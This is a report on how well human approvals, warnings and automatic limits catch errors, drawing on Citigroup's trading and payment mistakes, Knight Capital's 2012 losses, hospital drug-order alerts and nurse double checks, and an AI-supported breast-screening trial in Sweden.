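| Control | Could someone let the order through? | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single stocks | No | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft warnings in the first pop-up | Yes, with one click | 0 | $0 |
| Final confirmation | Yes, with one click | 0 | $0 |
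| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | No | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension during trading | Yes, if staff released the order | 242 | $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Yes, by not reacting | 0 | $0 |
| The trader's cancellation | Not applicable | 42 | About $25 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. The soft warnings stopped none of it, even though they applied to any single-stock order above $50 million, while hard blocks applied only above $2 billion. Firms have reason to set hard limits loosely, because a trader with a legitimate order can't click past a mistaken hard block.

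Even a loose limit can catch a typing error if the error is large enough. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, but its London desk did not. In 2022 New York's limit was $4 billion. That was 69 times the order the London trader intended, but the mistaken order was 111 times the limit. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket before any of it reached the market. New York had used this kind of block since 2013, and London added one 11 days after the incident.

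A $4 billion limit would not have stopped a smaller mistake, such as the trader entering $580 million, ten times the intended amount. The main protection would have been the soft warning at $100 million, so it matters whether traders read such warnings.

Citigroup had reason to suspect that traders weren't reading pop-up warnings carefully. In November 2020, a trader on the Delta One desk, which was also involved in the 2022 error, closed a similar pop-up without noticing a problem with the order. The trader said it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Such repetition encourages the habituation found in experiments on security warnings. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, an internal audit that year found that nobody monitored whether overrides in the same order system were appropriate. If managers had tracked the override rate, they could have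 investigated whether the limits were producing too many useless warnings.

The effect of the monitoring staff's failure depended on what the software did when nobody responded. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on, so the orders continued. The desk also failed to report the suspensions, but the suspended orders stayed frozen because someone had to release them. A second team's software hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team did not e-mail about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

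Like other incident reports, the notices can't establish a catch rate, because the same soft warnings may have stopped many typing errors on other days.

### Three approvals for one payment

The London trader had no second approver, but Citigroup's bank, Citibank, had three people approve a payment in August 2020 and still sent the wrong amount. Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also wired them about $894 million of its own money, the full outstanding principal, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank August 11* (2022), a summary of the appeal.

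One employee entered the payment, a second checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. In 2021 the federal district court in New York found that all three had misunderstood the same software settings. To pay the interest, they had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. According to the bank's manual, diverting the principal required changing three settings, but they changed only the one labeled "principal" and believed that was enough.

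The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. Even a correct payment would have sent the interest out of the bank, so the warning didn't show whether the payment was a mistake.

Three approvals are much less valuable when one misunderstanding can mislead everyone. Suppose that each person misses a fraction m of ordinary errors, independently of the others, and that a fraction s of errors mislead all three. Then:

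share of errors that all three miss = s + (1 − s) × m³

If each approver independently misses 10% of errors and no error misleads everyone, three approvers together miss one error in 1,000. If 2% of errors mislead everyone, the three miss 2.1%, or 21 times as many, and a fourth approver would reduce that only to 2.01%. These percentages are assumptions, but they show why adding approvers would have been a weak remedy at Citibank. The bank would probably have gained more from a screen that compared the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million it expected to pay.

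Showing the total might not have been enough, since the London trader clicked past a figure of $196 billion. A stronger design would require the approver to type the expected total from the original instruction, and would refuse the payment if its amount differed. Like number matching for login requests, this requires the approver to enter information, so a reflexive click isn't enough.

Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million from recipients. The district court ruled that the other lenders could keep roughly $500 million. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) reports that the ruling was later overturned. Law360's docket page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), records settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022, more than two years after the payment.

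### An $81 trillion credit

Citigroup made a much larger mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, traced the error to four small payments to an account in Brazil. A sanctions-screening system had blocked the payments in mid-March. The bank quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in its systems.

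The technology team told an employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to check the transaction missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

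No money left the bank. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes the bank as saying that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. This is plausible, since the amount was about 540 times Citigroup's market value. But if a later system could reject such a sum, the entry screen could have rejected it too, before a second person had to check it.

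The episode began with a false block of four harmless payments. The cost example at the start of the report counted a false block as five minutes of someone's work. This one also forced an employee to use an unfamiliar screen, which created a far greater risk than the original payments.

The other two Citigroup errors also involved workarounds. The London trader couldn't use a tool for building the basket because it was unavailable that morning, and Citibank's staff had to pay Revlon's interest by pretending to repay the loan. Workarounds are a reasonable place for an extra checkpoint, because staff make more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. But the checker needs to know the procedure, and few people may know how to use a screen that is rarely needed.

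Gandel and Franklin also report that Citigroup counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses of this size were unusual among US banks. Banks don't have to report near misses, so there is no comprehensive public count.

### What made a check independent

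In the $81 trillion case, the second official reviewed the same transaction as the first employee, but the third employee looked at account balances, where the error had a visible effect. In the Revlon case, all three people had the same mistaken belief about what one setting did. None of them tested that belief, so their separate approvals added little.

The trader who made the London error also caught it, which shows that a person can provide an independent check on their own work. The risk program calculated the desk's position separately from the order screen, and the trader knew roughly what it should be. The field that had reassured the trader earlier only repeated the number typed into the order, with a minus sign.

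A company can therefore improve a second approval by giving the approver different evidence. For a payment, this could be the customer's original instruction or a forecast of the account balance after the payment. Checking the actual balance afterward also helps, but only with mistakes the bank can reverse. Citigroup could undo an entry in its own ledger, but it had to ask other companies to return the Revlon money and could not simply cancel $1.4 billion of completed share sales.

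### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no second person check the change that caused its losses in 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code in late July to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth.

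That server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the number of shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest the function. When the market opened on August 1, the new system accidentally activated the function, and the server kept sending orders without counting the shares it had traded.

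Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million. That is about $10 million per minute of trading, compared with about $3.5 million per minute in Citigroup's London error.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. A second technician would have had to look at the servers, since just signing the first technician's checklist would have added nothing. If that technician needed half an hour, at $100 an hour, and would catch half of such mistakes, the $50 check would pay for itself if more than one installation in 4.6 million would otherwise cause a loss like Knight's. Software that compared the code on all eight servers would cost even less.

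Knight's staff also had warnings before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring program didn't display the account's limit, produced inaccurate reports when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to an automatic stop. Knight's unwanted positions eventually totaled about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second. The right limit might have been higher, since the account also held positions from ordinary business, but the unwanted positions would have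 reached even a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds.

The technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With instructions to stop trading before investigating, the staff would not have had to find the cause while losing $10 million a minute.

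### Automatic limits and kill switches

Knight was already subject to the market access rule, adopted in 2010 and meant to prevent such errors. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule. Brokers must have systematic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. People must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

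European Union rules divide the work similarly, and Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. Firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Someone authorised by senior management must approve a new algorithm before it starts trading, and staff must monitor trading as it happens. Firms also need a kill switch to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys identifies this requirement as Article 12 of the technical standards RTS 6.

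Under these rules, computers check each order, while people set the limits, approve new algorithms and decide when to halt trading. Having a person approve each order would be impractical, because reviewing one order for each trade Knight made that morning would take about 11,000 hours at ten seconds per order.

Automatic checks also add some delay, and even a very short delay may be expensive for firms that compete on speed. It matters much less for an order like the London basket, which the algorithm was supposed to sell over a whole day. Comparing the cost of the delay with the losses the checks prevent would require measurements from each firm's systems, including how many profitable trades the firm missed because of the checks.

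Automatic limits also depend on people to set them well. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, then did not review it for more than two years. During the London error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

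In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. Company policy required a risk committee to approve these changes, but the traders didn't know that, and the software evidently let them proceed without approval. A checkpoint on changes to limits would have required far fewer human decisions than one on every order, but it would have worked only if the software enforced it.

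A hard stop can also be disabled without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technicians switched off a redundant check, and a software bug also disabled a control against duplicate orders. In May an algorithm sent more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal orders, but Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled control was supposed to generate it. A firm could expose such a failure by regularly sending known bad orders through a test copy of the whole system. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following orders from one system to the next.

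A kill switch works only after someone or something detects the problem. In London, about three and a half minutes passed between the trader opening the risk program and cancelling the order. At the average rate, the algorithm sold another $350 million of shares in that time. A firm can shorten this delay by giving monitoring staff clear authority to halt trading, and can remove most of it by having the software stop automatically at a preset loss or position.

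### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

After the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which coincided with Citigroup's order, European supervisors examined how investment firms check orders before sending them. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes the exercise as a direct response to the crash. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) summarizes the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) results. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but they implemented and managed them differently and not always robustly.

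The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many ran these controls on an internal server that blocked orders that broke a limit. But some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood poorly how they worked. The FCA required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

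The FCA based its findings on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, so its judgment that the controls were adequate does not show what share of errors they catch. It found that some firms tested their algorithms in the live market with small pilot trades, which staff examined closely before allowing larger ones. This gives people time to notice a fault while its effects are still small, as a canary deployment does for software.

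After its review, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on these controls for national supervisors. It covers governance, testing, the outsourcing of trading systems, and the growing use of AI in algorithmic trading. The briefing is not binding, but Deloitte expects it to strongly influence how national authorities supervise firms.

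## Warnings and second checks on hospital drug orders

Hospitals check drug orders in much the same way banks check payments, with automatic warnings, a few hard stops, and second checks by colleagues. These controls are easier to judge than the pop-up that Citigroup's trader dismissed, because researchers can review a patient's records and decide whether a doctor was right to ignore a warning.

### From the order to the patient

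Suppose a doctor orders warfarin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who is already taking the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination makes bleeding much more likely. When the doctor signs the order, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a conflict, it usually shows a soft stop, a warning the doctor can override by picking a reason such as "will monitor".

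A pharmacist then reviews the order and phones the doctor if something looks wrong. A nurse takes the drug from the ward's stock, often from a locked dispensing cabinet, checks it against the order and confirms the patient's identity. For high-risk drugs, and for many drugs given to children, hospitals often require a second nurse to check the dose before the patient receives it.

### Justified and unjustified overrides

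Doctors override most of the warnings they see. A review of 23 studies found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Researchers who watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards saw them override 69% of 199 warnings (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). At two Saudi hospitals, the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and prescribers overrode 95% of all warnings (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*).

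Prescribers are right to override many of these warnings. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy warnings from one year at a hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9%. The drug was the one listed in the patient's allergy record in only 9.7% of cases. The rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded, presumably without serious trouble.

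The Alabama figures also suggest that prescribers override warnings by reflex. They overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of warnings about milder ones. Physicians told Masud and colleagues that they often see a warning coming and pick a meaningless reason to get past it, so stated reasons are weak evidence. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that the most common reason at another Saudi hospital was a promise to monitor the patient, which is easy to select and hard to verify.

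A better method is to have pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and judge each override against written criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The table combines the two rates for five sets of warnings. The first two rows come from Poly and colleagues, the third from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the fourth from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* and the last from Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. The last column assumes that the judged overrides were typical of the rest.

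| Warnings | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Unjustified overrides per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, Boston intensive care, 2009–2011 | 74% | 27% | 54 |
| Kidney, Boston intensive care, 2016–2017 | 97% | 88% | 12 |
| Kidney, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55 |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% | 19 |
| Mostly dose and kidney, Seoul emergency department | 93% | 96% | 4 |

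The sets with the highest override rates have the fewest unjustified overrides per 100 warnings. Between the two Boston periods, the hospital replaced its own software, whose warnings its staff had refined over the years, with a commercial system. The total number of warnings rose about fivefold, and many of the new kidney warnings concerned routine potassium and magnesium orders. Doctors overrode more warnings because more of them were pointless. The lower rate of unjustified overrides does not necessarily mean patients became safer. If kidney warnings also rose fivefold, there were about 60 unjustified overrides after the change for every 54 before it.

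Park and colleagues' data come closest to a catch rate. Three clinicians reviewed 382 warnings, chosen from types that doctors often override, and judged only 28 relevant to the patient. Doctors heeded 13 of those 28, a catch rate of 46%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 66%. In 8 other cases, the warning was irrelevant and the doctor's response was also wrong. These counts are uncertain because the clinicians often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded well. Still, 46% is far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. One likely reason is that a drug warning identifies a specific problem, while users shown a permission prompt have to find the problem in the command themselves.

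Inappropriate overrides are associated with harm. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event, meaning an injury from a medicine. The figure comes from the Boston intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, where there were 16.5 such events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For nearly all of these events, reviewers rated the drug as only a possible cause, because very sick patients can become confused or develop heart rhythm problems for other reasons.

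A warning that doctors usually override can still be cheap protection. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* (Alshehri and Alanazi, 2023) cites research in which it took 331 warnings to prevent one adverse drug event. If a doctor spends 10 seconds on each warning and the doctor's time costs $100 an hour, preventing one event costs $92. Adding a minute per warning for the interruption raises the cost to about $640. In the coding example, reviewing time alone cost about $20,400 per harmful command stopped, mostly because harmful commands were much rarer.

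### What each extra warning does to the others

More warnings can also make doctors less likely to heed any of them, a possibly larger harm that the sum above leaves out. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The clinics' software showed both drug warnings and reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder.

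A fall that steep means that adding reminders eventually reduces the total number accepted. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of reminders when they get one per visit:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |

Clinicians would act on no more reminders in total with six per visit than with one. The typical clinician in the study received about three per visit and accepted about 19%, and three is close to the number at which clinicians would act on the most reminders. However, this calculation assumes that each additional reminder causes the 30% drop in acceptance, and Ancker and colleagues only compared clinicians with one another. Clinicians who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients and may have less time for a vaccine. The researchers adjusted for the number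 of illnesses, but probably not for everything that makes a visit difficult.

Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, as it would have if clinicians became habituated to reminders the way people do to security warnings in experiments. Six reminders is a small sample, but the result suggests showing fewer reminders rather than redesigning old ones to look new. The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall further.

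Prescribers do heed some warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,361 warnings at Sanford Health, an American hospital group. The warnings appeared only for patients whose genetic tests showed that they break down certain painkillers slowly, which raises the risk of side effects such as stomach bleeding. Prescribers accepted 62.6% of the warnings overall. They accepted 96.1% when the patient had no earlier prescription for these painkillers, but only 25.1% when the patient had received one within the past 409 days.

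Part of this success comes from the design of the box. It removes the painkiller by default and offers a safer one, so a prescriber who clicks through without reading accepts the advice. In 43% of responses, the prescriber removed the painkiller and ordered nothing in its place, which may mean the patient didn't need it or nobody thought about the pain. The default was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the gap between 96.1% and 25.1%. Prescribers evidently noticed whether the patient had taken the drug before. They were not always right to rely on this history, since stomach bleeding can appear after long use of a drug that seemed harmless at first.

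### A near hard stop on warfarin

In 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested software that blocked the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole instead of warning about it. They published the results in 2010. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's medical center, that the interaction between these drugs was one of the very few "that have been shown to matter".

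*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts. The other group worked under the hospital's existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician after such an order.

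The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the first group. The second group saw no alerts, and it happened in 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered one. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who met the block as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The share of cases that ended in a reorder was about half as large with the block (42.8%) as without it (86.5%).

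The ten-minute rule makes the block's success hard to interpret. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 reorders in the first group were for warfarin. The message told clinicians that they could order warfarin if they stopped the antibiotic, so some who reordered it may have been following instructions. In the other group, if a pharmacist phoned after 15 minutes and changed the doctor's mind, the case would have counted as a failure. The rule could also count a harmful delay as a success if a clinician did not reorder a drug that the patient needed.

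Four patients in the first group had such a problem. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. In the records, the researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board nevertheless judged the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, after six months of a planned seven. The board had hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought withholding it from the second group might be unethical.

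If clinicians in the first group had behaved like those in the second, about 85 more of the 194 alerts would have ended in a reorder. The 52 patients averaged nearly four alerts each, so those 85 orders may represent about 23 patients. By this rough estimate, the block spared about six patients a quick reorder for every patient whose treatment it delayed. It was worth having only if more than about one in six of the spared patients would otherwise have come to harm as serious as a delay of a few days. That is unknown, because the researchers did not count bleeding. The block delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients, or 8%, but the true share could be anywhere between 2% and 19%. The researchers looked only for delays due to the block, so there is no comparable count for the phone calls.

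The block also became less effective after the first three months, though clinicians who faced it still responded better than the other group. After the trial, the hospital kept the pharmacists' phone calls. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where no alternative exists. Strom's example was an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Hardly any pregnant patient needs the drug, so a hard stop there would almost never be wrong. But some patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic, and software that can't identify those patients will sometimes block the right treatment.

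### Removing low-value warnings

Hospitals that can't block most risky orders can at least stop warning about safe ones. A few kinds of warning often account for a large share of overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found about 1,500 kinds of pop-up at the Mayo Clinic, not counting those for allergies and drug interactions. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The worst warned doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medications, and staff overrode it 299,523 times in six months. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the home medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

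Hospitals can't delete all eleven alerts. Several exist because regulations require staff to document something, so staff keep dismissing alerts that serve a legal purpose rather than a medical one. Others are useful but badly timed. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for one specific purpose and dismissing a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not the priority just then.

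Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy warnings by skipping drugs that a patient has already received. The lower figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. For the other patients, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure rests on the assumption that the later doses did no harm, which the researchers did not check.

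*Optimization of Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Rules in a Pediatric Hospital's Electronic Health Record* (Simpao, Ahumada and colleagues, 2015) describes how a committee at a children's hospital switched off interaction rules that it considered irrelevant, in three rounds. The median number of warnings per 100 orders fell from 58.7 to 25.1 for pharmacists, but only from 19.7 to 15.1 for prescribers. Reports of medication safety problems did not increase. That is encouraging but far from proof that the change was safe, since a modest rise in problems could easily have gone unnoticed. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) estimates that staff formally report only 10% to 20% of medication errors.

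Alshehri and Alanazi cite an automatic filter that removed 1,568 unnecessary warnings in three months, along with 106 legitimate ones, or about one legitimate warning for every 15 unnecessary ones. If doctors would have heeded 10% of those 106, the filter prevented about 11 good decisions, and doctors would have to heed at least 11 more of the remaining warnings to make up for the loss. Whether they do has to be measured. Sanford stopped showing its painkiller warnings in surgical areas in April 2023, partly to reduce fatigue, but acceptance elsewhere did not visibly improve. The overall rate was 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024.

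Hospitals can also make serious warnings look different from minor ones. Alshehri and Alanazi cite a comparison in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction warnings at a hospital that ranked them by severity, and 34% at one that did not. The 100% rate suggests that the software did not let anyone override the most severe warnings. If so, the comparison shows the effect of blocking overrides and provides little evidence about whether ranking makes people read more carefully.

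### What the pharmacist adds

A pharmacist sees the order after the doctor has dealt with the warnings and can ask why the patient needs the drug. In *The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors* (2004), Bobb, Gleason and colleagues had pharmacists at a Chicago hospital spend one week saving every order in which they found a prescribing error. The pharmacists saved 1,111 orders, or 62 per 1,000. According to Ye and Bronstein, reviewers of just over 1,000 prescribing errors judged that 11.5% would probably have harmed the patient. At that rate, the Chicago pharmacists stopped about seven such errors per 1,000 orders.

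If a pharmacist spends one minute on each order, at $100 an hour, checking 1,000 orders costs about $1,670, or $230 per potentially harmful error stopped. The Chicago hospital had not yet introduced computerized ordering, which Bobb and colleagues expected to prevent 43% of these errors. With those errors already prevented, pharmacist checks would cost about $410 for each remaining one stopped, still a good price for avoiding an injury. These figures include only the errors that pharmacists noticed, so they don't show what share pharmacists missed.

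Some hospitals save pharmacists' time by letting software release certain low-risk orders. Suppose that half of all orders qualify and that they contain 5% of the harmful errors. Checking the qualifying orders would cost about $4,100 per harmful error stopped, compared with about $210 for the rest. A serious drug injury can cost more than $4,100, so automatic release makes sense only if pharmacists do something more valuable with the time, such as joining doctors on their rounds. A hospital could test its rules before using them by having pharmacists review a sample of the orders that the software would release.

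Pharmacists also get too many warnings. Alshehri and Alanazi surveyed 106 pharmacists at a Saudi hospital, and 87.7% agreed that colleagues ignored important alerts because there were so many. When asked about an alert for a potentially dangerous combination of two types of antidepressant, 27% said they would change the prescription and 48% said they would not.

Nurses can also bypass the pharmacist by using the emergency override on dispensing cabinets, which lets them take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that nurses also use the override when nothing is urgent, sometimes because of queues or confusion about the rules. The review suggests that doctors write prescriptions promptly so that nurses have less reason to use it.

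### Two nurses and one answer

A second nurse is often the last check before a drug reaches the patient. How much that check adds depends on what the second nurse knows beforehand. Suppose a child needs a dose of morphine based on body weight. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, looks up the weight and calculates the volume alone before the two nurses compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "This is 2.5 milliliters, is that right?" The second nurse can then agree without calculating the volume, which takes less effort.

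Suppose, using invented percentages, that the first nurse gets 10% of dose calculations wrong and a second nurse who calculates independently catches 90% of those errors. Wrong doses then fall to 1%. If the second nurse instead accepts the first nurse's answer half of the time, 5.5% of doses are still wrong. Citibank's three approvers failed in the same way, because they all relied on the same mistaken belief.

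In *Associations Between Double-checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an independent check for only 1%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without one, but so few doses went unchecked that the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. With only 36 independent checks, the study could not show whether independent checks work better.

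Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rules did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for doses that one nurse checked alone. A nurse who asks for a second check probably has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows what to look for. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so it is also possible that careful nurses ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway.

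Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At $100 an hour, that comes to $10,700, more than six times the assumed cost of having a pharmacist review 1,000 orders. If the checks prevented one serious injury per 1,000 doses, they could easily be worth the money, but the research doesn't establish that they prevent any. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

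In the same hours, a hospital could require fewer double checks and make each one independent. The second nurse would calculate the dose and enter it into the software before seeing the first nurse's figure, and the software would hold the drug if the two differed. Routine tablets would need only one nurse, who could still call a colleague when something seemed wrong.

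## Doctors checking the output of medical AI

Doctors who check an AI system's output face the temptation to agree without working out the answer themselves, just as a second nurse can when told the dose before calculating it. AI systems now read scans, draft messages to patients and, in Utah, write prescriptions. The best evidence on how to divide the checking comes from a large Swedish trial of breast screening, in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two doctors read each scan.

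### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The paper assumes that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. If an hour costs $100, each reading costs $2 and each extra cancer found costs about $4,500. Many countries also have too few radiologists to sustain double reading.

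The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score before they started. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the scan without the program's marks around suspicious areas, then looked at the marks. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests.

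The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the latest count of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
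| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false positives. At 50 readings an hour, this saved about 970 hours, worth $97,000, or $1.83 per woman, before the cost of the software.

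The drop in interval cancers could easily be chance. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) calculate that the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

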